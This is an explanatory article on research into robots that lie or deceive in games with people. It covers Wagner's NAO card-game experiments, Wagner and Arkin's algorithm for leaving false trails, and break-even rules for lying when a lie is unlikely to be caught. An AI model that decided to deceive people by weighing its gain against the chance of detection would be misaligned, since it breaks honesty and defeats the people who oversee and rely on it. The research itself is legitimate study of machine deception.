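# Robots that lie in games with people: reward, punishment and the cost of lying

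## What counts as a lie, a reward and a punishment

A robot talking with a person can sometimes gain more, or do the person more good, by saying something false than by telling the truth. Researchers usually study these situations as games, in the game theory sense. Each player has a short list of possible actions, and every combination of actions gives each player some number of points, which stand for whatever the players care about. A robot that chooses its words by adding up points will lie whenever lying adds up to more, so its honesty depends on the game's rewards and punishments and on how likely the punishment is.

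The main example is a guessing game with playing cards. A robot looks at a card that the person cannot see, and the person guesses whether it is red or black. The robot then announces whether the guess was right, but does not have to show the card. Points depend on whether the person *believes* the guess was right, so the robot's announcement can affect the score. Alan Wagner, in *Lies and Deception* (2016), played this game with a NAO, a humanoid robot that has cameras, speakers and speech recognition. He compares the person to a student deciding whether to use a professor's recommendation letter without having read it, who can only go by what he or she knows of the professor.

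### Lies and deception

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is false. If a robot misreads a red card as black and announces black, it has made a mistake. If it misreads the card the same way but announces red because red scores better, it has lied, even though the card is red.

Wagner's own definition, which follows the philosopher Thomas Carson, also requires the statement to be false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a traditional definition without that requirement, but under which the speaker must intend the other person to believe the statement. Some philosophers reject this condition. They point, for example, to a frightened witness who testifies falsely to avoid retaliation, but doesn't hope to fool anyone because the evidence against the defendant is overwhelming. The disagreement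 hardly matters for a robot playing for points, since a false announcement in the card game helps the robot only if the person believes it.

In the encyclopedia's traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that one knows or thinks is false. Unlike lying, deceiving doesn't require a statement. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though he were going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. Deception also has to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

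Wagner agrees with the encyclopedia that some deceptions are not lies and some lies do not deceive, but he uses a different definition of deception. He borrows one on which deception is "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Camouflage fits this definition, although it contains no statement. So does the behaviour of an earlier robot that he built with Ronald Arkin, which learned to leave a false trail in a game of hide-and-seek. Wagner counts a white lie as a lie without deception, because it is a statement that does not benefit the person who tells it. The encyclopedia, however, treats white lies as deceptive, because a husband who praises a dress he finds ugly means his wife to believe him.

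Wagner's scheme is also inconsistent. He lists the half-truth as a kind of deceptive lie, and gives the example of a thief who truthfully denies stealing one item while hiding the theft of another. By his own definition the thief isn't lying, because he believes what he says. The encyclopedia calls a true statement that misleads a palter. A designer who forbids a robot to lie therefore hasn't stopped it from misleading people with true statements.

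### Who gains and who loses

When a robot counts points, it is useful to sort lies by how they affect the liar and the partner. A deceptive lie, such as a bluff in poker, benefits the liar and harms the partner. A prosocial lie benefits the person who hears it. Wagner adds that a prosocial lie leaves the liar worse off, but in his payoffs for a white lie, the liar gets zero points whether he lies or not, so it makes more sense to drop that condition from the definition.

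Economists divide lies into more types, according to who gains and who loses. In *White Lies* (2012), Erat and Gneezy distinguish altruistic white lies, which help the other person and hurt the liar, from Pareto white lies, which help both. Their scheme also allows for selfish black lies, which help the liar and hurt the other person, and spiteful black lies, which hurt both. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (2020), a review with a new experiment, adds lies that leave one side's payoff unchanged. Wagner's white lie is one of these, which the review calls an altruistic neutral lie.

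The same false message can be a prosocial lie or a deceptive lie, depending on the payoffs. In a common laboratory game, the sender privately sees the result of a die roll or coin toss and tells another player, the receiver, "the correct answer is" some number. The receiver then picks a number. In the baseline that the review describes, both players earn 20 if the receiver picks correctly and 30 if the receiver picks wrongly, and only the sender knows this. A false message that the receiver follows therefore raises both players' earnings from 20 to 30, which makes it a prosocial lie. If only the receiver's payoff for a wrong pick changed, from 30 to 10, the same message would be a deceptive lie.

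Outside the laboratory, people seem more willing to tell lies that spare someone's feelings than lies that benefit themselves. Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues (2014), in *Everybody Else Is Doing It*, asked 1,687 pairs of friends, relatives and other acquaintances how likely they were to tell various small lies, on a scale from 0 to 10. Lies such as telling a friend that her dull birthday party was lovely averaged a little over 6, while those such as inventing an emergency to excuse speeding averaged about 3. These are people's guesses about their own conduct, and every lie on the list was minor.

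### Reading an outcome matrix

An outcome matrix is a table that gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In the example below, which uses made-up numbers, the robot has announced something to a person, who can accept the announcement or challenge it. A challenge exposes the announcement if it was a lie.

| | Robot tells the truth | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | robot 0, person 0 | robot +10, person −10 |
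| **Person challenges** | robot 0, person −5 | robot −20, person +20 |

Each column of the table is an action by the robot, each row is an action by the person, and the cell where they meet shows what each gains or loses. Positive numbers are rewards and negative numbers are punishments. If the robot lies and the person accepts it, the robot gains 10 points and the person loses 10. If the person challenges an honest announcement, the person loses 5 for the false accusation and the robot is no worse off. Each number is a net figure, the reward minus the cost. Wagner notes that the differences between actions matter, rather than the absolute size of the numbers, so adding 100 to all of the robot's payoffs would not change its best choice.

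The robot picks the column but not the row. It has to estimate how often this person challenges and weight each payoff by its probability. The weighted sum is the expected value of the action. If the person challenges one announcement in five, a lie is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4 points.

Suppose a robot gains 10 points for a lie that goes unchallenged, loses 20 for a lie the person challenges, and gets 0 for telling the truth. If the person challenges a fifth of the time, lying has an expected value of 4 points, which is the average per round over many rounds. A robot that maximizes only its own points will therefore lie. If the person challenges half the time, the expected value of lying is −5, and the robot does better to be honest.

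### Three things people call the cost of lying

The −20 in the table is a penalty that the robot receives only when the partner catches a lie, so its effect depends on whether the partner challenges. If the partner never does, even a penalty of 2,000 points would have no effect.

Unlike a penalty, a lying cost applies to every lie, whether or not the liar is caught. In people, it appears as a reluctance to lie. Erat and Gneezy found that a large fraction of their participants would not tell a lie even when it would have benefited both sides, and interpreted this as an aversion to lying itself. This interpretation is open to dispute, because a sender who expects the receiver to ignore the message may have other reasons for telling the truth. A robot has a lying cost only if someone programs it in. If a designer subtracts 5 points from the robot's utility for each lie, the lie that was worth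 4 points is now worth −1, and the robot becomes honest even though the person is no more suspicious and the penalty is no larger.

A person who catches the robot lying may also stop believing it, even when it tells the truth, which would deprive it of gains in later rounds. The table omits this loss of trust because it covers only one round. Several philosophers consider trust central to what lying is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Fried holds that a speaker who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, so a liar makes and breaks a promise at the same time.

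These costs are easy to confuse, and Wagner moves from one to another. He introduces his second experiment by remarking that most people associate a cost with lying, which sounds like a lying cost, but the experiment uses a penalty. The robot loses points only when a person challenges a false announcement. It also could not lose anyone's trust. Wagner fixed in advance how often each person would challenge, so catching the robot in a lie made nobody more suspicious in the next round.

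### Whether a robot can lie at all

A lie, by definition, requires a belief, and the NAO had nothing that most people would readily call one. Wagner acknowledges that his robot had no concept of a lie. The rules of the game let it make a statement that did not match the card, and it did so when the points favoured that option. But it had a record of the card's colour from its camera and could announce something different, which is enough to meet the definition on a modest reading of "believes". *Deception detection in educational AI* (2024), a study of Japanese schoolchildren and robots, defines a robot's lie similarly, as a claim that contradicts both the truth and the robot's current knowledge, so a robot that is merely ignorant or mistaken does not lie.

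*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that current AI systems can neither lie nor con, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. In its account, language models, the programs behind chatbots, only recombine word sequences from the texts they were trained on, and the meaning of the words cannot matter to them.

Researchers can work around this objection without answering it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) take a model's belief to be the answer it gives to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. They give a model an incentive to misstate a fact, then separately ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. They record a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts a stable neutral answer. Inaccuracy is recorded separately,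 when the neutral answer is itself wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, also bases its definition on what the model believes at the time, and says explicitly that a true statement can be a lie.

This separates lies from errors, and a game with rewards and penalties needs little more than that, though it doesn't prove that a language model understands anything. The objection also seems weaker against a card-playing robot than against a chatbot, since anyone with access to the program can compare the colour the camera registered with the colour the robot announced.

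In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They derive the second condition from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. If they are right, and if lying requires asserting, then a machine that nobody can punish cannot lie. It is not obvious whether taking points from a NAO counts as a sanction.

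Ordinary speakers don't seem to share these reservations. For *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States through an online work platform and kept 333 after checks on attention, comprehension and native language. Each read a short story about Ken, who staffs the reception desk of a London hotel. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that the manager is not in the hotel. Some readers were told that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence. In half of the stories, the manager was in her office. In the other half, she had gone out on an errand without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true by accident.

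When the statement was false, 92 percent of readers said Ken had lied, whether he was a man or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 percent said the man had lied and 64 percent said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. So most people go by what the speaker believes, though the truth of the statement also matters to some. Fewer than one in five thought the accidentally true statement had deceived the guest, which fits the distinction between lying and deceiving.

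In Kneer's story, Ken "thinks" the manager is in, whether Ken is a man or a machine, so readers never had to decide whether a robot can have a belief. They also judged only a written scene, and Kneer himself calls for laboratory tests with physical robots.

Kneer also asked readers to rate blame on a scale from 1 to 7. They blamed the robot about as much as the man, and blamed both more when the statement was false. He worries that people who blame the robot may be too lenient with whoever set it to lie.

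## How payoffs and disposition lead a robot to lie

Two robots can play the same game for the same points, and one may lie where the other tells the truth, because only one gives weight to the person's score. Wagner models this with interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in a 1978 book. According to the theory, people adjust the rewards and costs of a situation to fit their own character, habits and feelings, then respond to the adjusted values. Most adults playing a game with a child, for example, lean towards altruism and fairness, so they don't play simply to win.

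The adjustment starts with a given matrix, which contains the points that the situation offers each player. The player's disposition transforms it into an effective matrix, which contains what each outcome is worth to that player. The player then uses the effective matrix to choose an action. Wagner picked this theory because psychologists had tested it on people and a robot can carry out the transformation with simple arithmetic. Other robotics researchers have since drawn on it. In *Committing to interdependence*, Razin and Feigh (2021) use it to connect research on trust in robots with research on trust in game theory, two fields that had developed separately for more than thirty years.

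### Four dispositions in one game

An egoistic player bases its decisions on its own payoffs, and an altruistic player bases them on its partner's. A cooperative player uses the sum of the two, and a competitive player uses its own payoff minus its partner's.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player either cooperates or doesn't, shows how much this matters. The second column below gives the payoffs used in Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* (2011). The columns after it show how much a robot with each disposition values each outcome.

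| Outcome | Points (robot, person) | Egoistic | Altruistic | Cooperative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Only the robot cooperates | 0, 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | −12 |
| Only the person cooperates | 12, 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither cooperates | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The egoistic robot does better by not cooperating, whatever the person does. It gets 12 rather than 8 if the person cooperates, and 4 rather than 0 if the person doesn't. The altruistic robot cooperates, because cooperating is worth 8 rather than 0 to it in the first case and 12 rather than 4 in the second. The cooperative robot also cooperates, since doing so is worth 16 rather than 12 in the first case and 12 rather than 8 in the second. The competitive robot doesn't cooperate, because cooperating is worth 0 rather than 12 in the first case and −12 rather than 0 in the second.

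The egoistic and competitive robots act alike here but behave differently in other games. A competitive robot, unlike an egoistic one, would give up 5 of its own points to make the person lose 10.

Wagner lists four more dispositions. A fair player minimizes the gap between the two scores. An ascetic player minimizes its own score, a malevolent player minimizes the partner's, and a vengeful player minimizes the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fair robot would try to match the person's move, because the gap is then 0 instead of 12. It would have to predict that move, which none of the robots in the table needs to do.

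Wagner defines a disposition as a stable trait, but also allows it to vary with the context and the partner. This makes the theory hard to refute when it is applied to people, since almost any choice fits some disposition. This is less of a problem with a robot, because the designer sets its disposition.

### When a robot has a reason to deceive

Wagner first applied these ideas to deception without words in work with Arkin, published from 2009 on. Their running example is a valuable robot on a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide, and would benefit if the attackers looked in the wrong place.

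Wagner and Arkin argue that a robot has reason to deceive only if its payoff depends on what the other side does and the two sides' interests conflict. A robot hiding from soldiers would have no reason to mislead them if it lost nothing by being found. If the robot and the soldiers wanted the same outcome, a true signal would serve both.

A 2007 experiment by Dario Floreano and colleagues, which Wagner and Arkin describe, supports the condition about conflict. Floreano's group let signalling evolve in colonies of robots. Colonies of genetically similar robots readily evolved cooperative signals. But when the robots in a colony were dissimilar and selection acted on individuals instead of whole colonies, they evolved to signal that they were near food when they weren't.

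A program can check both conditions by using an outcome matrix to calculate two measures from interdependence theory, dependence and correspondence. Correspondence is −1 for a purely competitive game and 1 for a purely cooperative one. In Wagner and Arkin's program, a situation warrants deception if dependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies, with dependence of 0.8 and correspondence of −0.8. A trust situation, such as lending a friend money, has dependence of 1.0 but doesn't qualify because its correspondence is 0.2.

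The thresholds look somewhat arbitrary. A purely competitive game, which should be the clearest case for deception, has a dependence of 0.5 and passes the threshold by only 0.01. Chicken, a game in which each player chooses between a safe action and a risky one, has the same two scores as the trust situation, so the rule should reject it. Wagner and Arkin nevertheless classify it as "Yes/No", depending on the exact payoffs. They call the match between their rule and human practice preliminary, and ask for psychological experiments to test it.

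To find out how much such a rule could be worth, the researchers filled 1,000 two-by-two matrices with random payoffs and had two simulated players choose actions from each. The conditions for deception held in 191 of them. In those games, the deceiver could make the other player act on a false matrix, which raised the deceiver's average payoff significantly, even if the trick failed one time in five. The researchers assumed that the deceiver had some way of making the other player believe the false matrix, and did not examine how a robot could do this.

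### Leaving a false trail

Wagner and Arkin developed an algorithm for choosing a false clue and tested it on hide-and-seek. The hider picks one of three corridors at random, and the seeker can search only one. The seeker gains 10 points for finding the hider and loses 10 otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse.

The algorithm first works out what the hider wants the seeker to believe. Suppose the hider chooses the left corridor. Searching there is really worth +10 to the seeker, and searching anywhere else is worth −10. The algorithm subtracts 20 from the first number and adds 20 to the others. This produces what Wagner and Arkin call the induced matrix, in which the left corridor is worth −10 and the other two are worth +10.

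It then uses a partner model to estimate how the seeker would interpret each clue the hider could leave. In one example, a heat source, a noise and a set of tracks all point to the right-hand corridor, and the model gives a 93 percent probability that the hider is there. The hider leaves the clue whose predicted effect comes closest to the induced matrix, and then goes to its real hiding place. It leaves the clue first because a clue is useless once the seeker has chosen a corridor.

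A clue also has to suit the seeker's sensors. Coloured camouflage, for example, would not fool a robot that relies on infrared. In the simulations, each seeker had some combination of infrared sensor, microphone and camera, or none. Before choosing a clue, the hider could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about this equipment, and the seeker answered honestly. The hider escaped 78 percent of the time when it asked nothing and 95 percent when it asked all three.

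Without any deception, the hider would escape a seeker that searches at random 67 percent of the time. The highest possible escape rate was about 96 percent, because one of the eight types of seeker had no sensors and so could not be affected by clues. A fully informed hider therefore did about as well as possible. However, the seekers did not allow for fake clues, and they could not learn from being fooled because each encounter started afresh.

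Wagner and Arkin also ran 20 trials with Rovios, small wheeled robots that carry a webcam. The hider drove towards one hiding place, knocking over coloured markers on the way, and then turned off towards another. The hider escaped in 15 trials. This is weak evidence by itself, because a seeker searching at random would miss at least 15 times in about 30% of such 20-trial series.

The individual trials are more convincing. The hider left the wrong trail in seven of them, for example by missing the markers altogether, and all five of its failures were among those seven. It fooled the seeker in all 13 trials in which it left the trail it intended, which would happen by luck in about one of every 200 such series. So the robot had trouble knocking over the right markers, but its method of choosing a clue worked, at least against a trusting opponent.

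### Polite lies, white lies and bluffs

A robot that followed Wagner and Arkin's two conditions would never lie to someone whose interests matched its own. They reasoned that the truth would then benefit both sides. This makes sense when someone is searching for something, because good information improves the search, but not when people gain or lose from a belief itself, as when a host is pleased to hear that a bad meal was delicious.

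Wagner's later work on spoken lies covers these cases by giving each type of lie its own payoff matrix. Two of these matrices have a single row because the partner has nothing to decide.

| | If the speaker tells the truth (speaker, partner) | If the speaker lies (speaker, partner) |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite lie** | −10, −10 | +10, +10 |
| **White lie** | 0, −10 | 0, +10 |

A bluff needs a larger payoff matrix because the other player can call it. Its payoffs range from −20 to +20, so more is at stake than in a polite lie or a white lie.

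Wagner distinguishes three kinds of lie by how the players' payoffs are related. With a polite lie, the two payoffs rise and fall together. With a bluff, one player's gain tends to be the other's loss. With a white lie, the liar has nothing to gain or lose.

Many people would call a guest's praise for a bad meal both a polite lie and a white lie. In Wagner's scheme, it is a polite lie if the guest would also suffer from the host's disappointment, and a white lie otherwise.

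Whether a robot lies depends on its disposition as well as the payoff matrix. Given the white-lie matrix, an altruistic robot lies, because it counts the partner's +10 as its own. A competitive robot tells the truth, because this puts it 10 points ahead of the partner instead of 10 behind. An egoistic robot gets 0 either way, so its choice depends on how the programmer told it to break ties, and even a tiny lying cost would make it tell the truth.

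### The card game

In Wagner's card-guessing game, changing only the robot's payoffs can change the type of lie it tells. The person always gains 10 points for believing that the guess was right and loses 10 for believing that it was wrong. The robot has the same payoffs as the person in the cooperative version and the opposite payoffs in the competitive version, where it gains 10 when the person believes the guess was wrong and loses 10 when the person believes it was right.

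Knowing which belief the robot wants the person to have helps predict when it will lie. The robot will make the announcement that produces this belief, so it will be lying whenever the belief is false.

In the cooperative game, an egoistic robot gains 10 if the person believes the guess was right, so it always announces that the guess was right. This is a lie whenever the guess was wrong. An altruistic robot uses the person's payoffs instead of its own, but the two are identical in this game, so it does the same thing. Wagner classes these lies as mixed because both players benefit.

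In the competitive game, the two dispositions lead to opposite lies. The egoistic robot gains points when the person believes that the guess was wrong, so it lies when the guess was right. With this deceptive lie, the robot gains 10 points and the person loses 10. The altruistic robot bases its choice on the person's payoffs, which are higher when the person believes that the guess was right, so it lies when the guess was wrong. With this prosocial lie, the robot loses 10 points when it could have gained 10 by telling the truth.

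### What happened when the NAO played

The NAO played 20 rounds in each of the four conditions. It identified the card with its camera, used speech recognition to hear which colour the person had guessed, and then announced a colour aloud. A coin flip determined each guess. Wagner reports these results:

| Game and robot's disposition | Lied when guess was right | Lied when guess was wrong | Lied overall | Average points (person, robot) |
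|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, altruistic | 0% | 100% | 60% | +10, +10 |
| Cooperative, egoistic | 0% | 100% | 70% | +10, +10 |
| Competitive, altruistic | 0% | 100% | 55% | −10, +10 |
| Competitive, egoistic | 100% | 0% | 55% | −10, +10 |

The robot lied in exactly the rounds where the theory predicted a lie. The differences in how often it lied overall come only from the coin. When the egoistic robot played the cooperative game, for example, the person happened to guess wrong in 14 of the 20 rounds, and the robot lied in those 14.

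The program calculated what each announcement was worth and chose the better one, so this perfect record was almost guaranteed as long as the robot perceived the cards and guesses correctly. The run shows that the robot could see, hear and calculate well enough to play 80 rounds as intended.

It does not show how people respond to a lying robot, because nothing the person did depended on what the robot said. Wagner reports no measure of whether the person believed the announcements, and the scoring assumed the person did.

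Real players would probably have stopped believing the robot. In three of the conditions, it announced in every round that the guess was right, and in the fourth it always announced that the guess was wrong. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row by coin flip is about one in a million. An announcement that never varies also carries no information about the card, so a player who noticed the pattern would ignore it, and the robot's lies would then not affect the score.

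Wagner concludes that prosocial and deceptive lies "emerge naturally" from the combination of situation and disposition. The payoffs and the disposition determined when the robot lied, but Wagner had programmed in the option of lying. He leaves open how a robot might discover this option for itself, but suggests that it could learn by watching someone else lie.

The average points in the third row of the table also appear to be wrong. They come from the manuscript of Wagner's chapter for *Robots that Talk and Listen* (2015), edited by Judith Markowitz. In this condition, the altruistic robot told the person in every round that the guess was right. Under the rules of the competitive game, the person should therefore have averaged +10 and the robot −10, but the manuscript reverses the two figures.

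The altruistic robot's +10 and the person's −10 are most likely a copying mistake, because the same pair of numbers appears, correctly, for the egoistic robot in the competitive game. An altruistic robot counts the person's points as its own, which could explain the robot's +10 as an effective payoff, but not the person's −10. The lie rates fit the prediction and are probably sound.

### Why a cooperative game hides a liar's disposition

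A robot may also need to infer the disposition behind a person's lie. Wagner gives the example of a patient who lies to get out of physical therapy. If the patient is avoiding one type of therapy, the robot can offer another. If the patient avoids all therapy, the problem lies in the patient's disposition and is harder to fix.

Wagner argues that the robot can't distinguish altruism from egoism in a cooperative situation, and the first two rows of the results show why. The altruistic and egoistic robots lied in the same circumstances, whenever the guess was wrong, so an observer could not have known whether a robot was lying to gain points for the person or for itself.

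However, Wagner goes too far in predicting that a robot in a cooperative game will tell this lie "regardless of its disposition". His own list of dispositions includes exceptions. A malevolent robot would want the person to believe that the guess was wrong, so it would lie when the guess was right. A competitive robot would have no preference, because the two scores are equal whatever the person believes. Wagner tested only altruistic and egoistic robots.

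A small extension of his scheme shows how much we can learn from each game. In it, a player values an outcome at its own points plus *w* times its partner's points. The weight *w* is 0 for an egoistic player, 1 for a cooperative player and −1 for a competitive player. An altruistic player is the extreme case, with a *w* so large that its own points hardly count.

In the cooperative card game, the person's belief that the guess was right is worth 10 + 10*w* to the robot, and the belief that it was wrong is worth −10 − 10*w*. The first value is larger whenever *w* is above −1, so all robots in that range tell the same lies, whether they are selfless, selfish or even mildly spiteful.

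In the competitive game, the corresponding values are −10 + 10*w* and 10 − 10*w*. Unless *w* is above 1, meaning the robot cares more about the person's points than its own, it does not want the person to believe that the guess was right. A robot that cares about the person, but less than about itself, will deceive just as a complete egoist would.

Wagner describes another version of the game, in which the robot gets the same reward whatever the person believes, much like a game show announcer. He reports no test of it. Only the person's points vary, so the robot will want the person to feel successful if *w* is above 0 and unsuccessful if it is below. The robot's choice would therefore show whether it has goodwill or ill will toward the person. In the competitive version, the choice shows only whether the robot is self-sacrificing.

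A robot could therefore narrow down a person's disposition by changing the payoffs and seeing which lies the person still tells. Wagner similarly suggests that the robot may have to be more confrontational to find out. In therapy, a robot that creates a conflict of interest to test a patient may lose the patient's cooperation.

The robot would also need to know what each outcome is worth to the person. A patient who falsely claims to be exhausted may be trying to avoid pain that the robot's payoff matrix leaves out. The robot might then blame the patient's character for a lie that the situation explains. The card experiment doesn't show whether a robot could avoid this mistake, because Wagner set the payoffs and the dispositions, so the robot never had to infer either.

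## Weighing the gain from a lie against the chance of being caught

In Wagner's first card game, the person could not dispute what the robot announced, so lying carried no risk. If the person can challenge an announcement, the robot has to weigh what it gains from a successful lie against what it loses from a failed one.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the person catches a lie. The robot should lie if

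(1 − *p*) × (payoff of an undetected lie) + *p* × (payoff of a caught lie) > payoff of the truth.

These are the payoffs in the robot's effective matrix for the current round, so they leave out any later loss of trust.

The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which lying and telling the truth are worth the same. If *G* is the payoff of an undetected lie, *C* the payoff of a caught lie and *T* the payoff of the truth, then

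break-even *p* = (*G* − *T*) / (*G* − *C*).

In the earlier example, an undetected lie earns the robot 10 points, a caught lie loses it 20 and the truth earns 0. The break-even probability of being caught is 10/30, or one third. The robot needs two successful lies to make up for each one that fails, so it should lie only to people who catch fewer than one lie in three.

The formula assumes that the robot gets a smaller reward for telling the truth than for a successful lie, but a larger one than for a caught lie. If even a caught lie brings a larger reward than the truth, the robot will lie no matter how suspicious the person is.

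Raising the penalty lowers the break-even probability. In the example, it falls to one fifth with a penalty of 40 points and to one tenth with a penalty of 90. To keep the robot honest with someone who catches only one lie in ten, a designer would need a penalty of more than 90 points for a lie that gains 10.

### Becker's economics of crime

The same rule is central to the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

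*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

Here *Y* is the offender's income from the offence, including any psychological reward; *f* is the punishment expressed in money; *p* is the probability of conviction; and *U* is the utility the person gets from a given income. On this account, criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else, but their benefits and costs differ.

For a robot that simply adds up points, the formula reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Doubling the chance of punishment then deters it exactly as much as doubling the punishment.

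People may care about risk as well as their average loss. A 10 percent chance of losing $100 and a 20 percent chance of losing $50 both mean an average loss of $10, but the first is riskier. Becker showed that a larger punishment deters people who dislike risk more than a higher probability of conviction does, and that the reverse is true for people who like risk. Experienced judges commonly believed that the probability matters more. Becker reasoned that if they were right, offenders must like risk.

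Becker also pointed out that catching offenders is expensive, while collecting a fine costs society very little. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and fine them heavily. A robot's designer might be tempted to do the same, since deducting points uses no resources, but this works only if the robot's decisions take into account the chance of being caught.

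### How people respond to fines for lying

Laske, in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, tested whether people weigh the gain from a lie against the chance of being caught. In her game, a sender started with $10 and reported a die roll to a receiver. If the receiver then picked the true number, the sender earned another $5 and the receiver earned $15. Otherwise, the sender earned $15 and the receiver $5. Most senders knew that Laske might audit their message and that an audited liar would lose either half or all of their earnings.

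A sender who expected the receiver to follow the message could earn $15 by telling the truth or $25 by lying successfully. On average, lying and telling the truth earn the same amount when the chance of an audit is 80 percent with the low fine or 40 percent with the high fine. A sender who cared only about money should therefore have lied in every condition except the one that combined the high fine with a 50 percent chance of an audit.

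About 150 people faced each combination of fine and probability, and each person saw only one. The table shows how many of them lied.

| Chance of an audit | Low fine ($12.50) | High fine ($25) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| 25% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 23.0% |

Without audits, 52 percent of participants lied. The possibility of an audit reduced lying, and doubling the fine reduced it by about another third. But raising the chance of an audit from 5 to 50 percent made no detectable difference. When Laske compared two conditions in which a lie had the same expected payoff of $18.75, 34 percent lied with the low fine and a 50 percent chance of an audit, compared with 23 percent with the high fine and a 25 percent chance.

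These break-even figures are probably too high, because only 65 percent of receivers followed the message. A receiver who ignores a true message picks a wrong number, which earns the honest sender the larger prize. If senders had foreseen this, their break-even probabilities would have been roughly 50 and 25 percent. They would still have had a clear financial reason to lie when the chance of an audit was 5 or 10 percent. Laske also paid the bonus to only one participant in 20, so the stakes were smaller than they look.

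Laske suggests that people find it hard to judge whether a probability is large or small when they see only one, so they go by the size of the fine. Two further experiments support this. In one, each sender decided what to do at all four probabilities. From the lowest probability to the highest, lying fell from 44 to about 18 percent with the low fine and from 20 to 3 percent with the high fine.

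In the other experiment, 929 people played 20 rounds and learned after each one whether they had been audited. In the first round, they again ignored the probability of an audit. Over the remaining rounds, those with the low fine lied 30 percent of the time if the chance was 5 percent, and 19 percent of the time if it was 50 percent.

This may help explain why earlier research is so divided. Laske reviews 13 experiments on deterrence, most of them about tax evasion, theft or free-riding. Some found that the size of the fine matters more, some that the chance of being caught does, and others that the two are interchangeable. Participants in all 13 made repeated decisions, and in most they also faced several probabilities, which they could compare. *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a survey of crime studies, concludes that the probability of punishment deters crime more than its severity does.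 Habitual offenders may have learned from experience how often they get caught.

Lying doesn't always increase when the chance of being caught falls. Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018), in *Punishing liars*, let people impose severe punishments on liars at no cost to themselves. Honesty remained high even when the chance of detecting a lie fell considerably, but moderate monitoring worked less well than either high or very low monitoring. The expected-value rule can't explain this, because less monitoring should never make lying less attractive when the punishment is fixed.

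A robot can easily weigh the gain from a lie against *p*, the chance of being caught, but it has difficulty finding out what *p* is. If it has the correct value, it will respond to a change from 5 to 50 percent as readily as to a change in the penalty.

### The challenge game

In Wagner's second experiment, the person still gains 10 points when the NAO says the guess was right and loses 10 when it says the guess was wrong, but can now challenge the announcement. If the person exposes a lie, they gain a 20-point bonus and the robot loses 20 points. If the person wrongly disputes an honest announcement that the guess was wrong, they lose another 20 points and the robot earns 30 in total.

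Wagner made the robot choose between lying and losing points by telling the person the colour of the card, so every guess was right. The robot then lost 10 points for an honest announcement and gained 10 for a successful lie.

The payoff of a caught lie is less clear. The rules include a 20-point punishment, but the robot apparently also loses the usual 10 points because the person guessed right, for a total of −30. This reading fits the total scores in all three versions of the experiment. If the robot lost only 20 points for a caught lie, one of the totals would mean the person had caught ten and two-thirds lies.

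With a payoff of −30 for a caught lie, the break-even probability of being challenged is (10 + 10) / (10 + 30), or 0.5. Wagner used two types of partner, one that challenged with probability 0.2 and another that challenged with probability 0.8.

| | Person challenges 20% of the time | Person challenges 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot tells the truth** | −10 | −10 |
| **Robot lies** | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−30) = −22 |

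Lying earns the robot 12 more points per round than telling the truth if the person rarely challenges it, but 12 fewer if the person challenges it often. The robot therefore needs to identify which type of person it is facing.

### How the robot learns who challenges

The robot started with no expectation of how often people would challenge. It built a partner model for each person and revised it as they played. In *The Impact of Stereotyping Errors on a Robot's Social Development*, Wagner (2012) describes a partner model as containing the features the robot uses to recognize a person, the actions that person can take, and what the person gains from each combination of actions. In the challenge game, the model also had to reflect how likely the person was to challenge. The simplest estimate is the share of announcements the person has challenged so far.

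A model of one partner is no use with a stranger, so the robot also sorted people into types. After playing with someone, it compared its model of that person with the others it had stored. The sorting algorithm starts with each model in its own group and merges groups that are similar enough. The centre of each remaining group serves as a model of a typical member, which Wagner calls a stereotype. In the challenge game, the groups were people who tended to challenge the robot's announcements and people who tended to accept them.

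The robot then had to recognize a new person's type by sight. It trained a decision tree, a program that classifies things by checking their features one after another. Rare challengers wore a green doctor's uniform and frequent challengers an orange prisoner's uniform, so the tree needed to check only the colour of the shirt. When someone new arrived in orange, the robot could start with the estimate it had learned from other people in orange.

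In Wagner's earlier work, robots that used stereotypes needed 5.75 fewer interactions, out of 20, to predict a partner's actions correctly 80 percent of the time.

### What the robot learned to do

The robot played six rounds with each of four people. Judging from the lie rates, two of the four challenged often and two rarely. Wagner drew up a random schedule of challenges in advance and used it in every condition.

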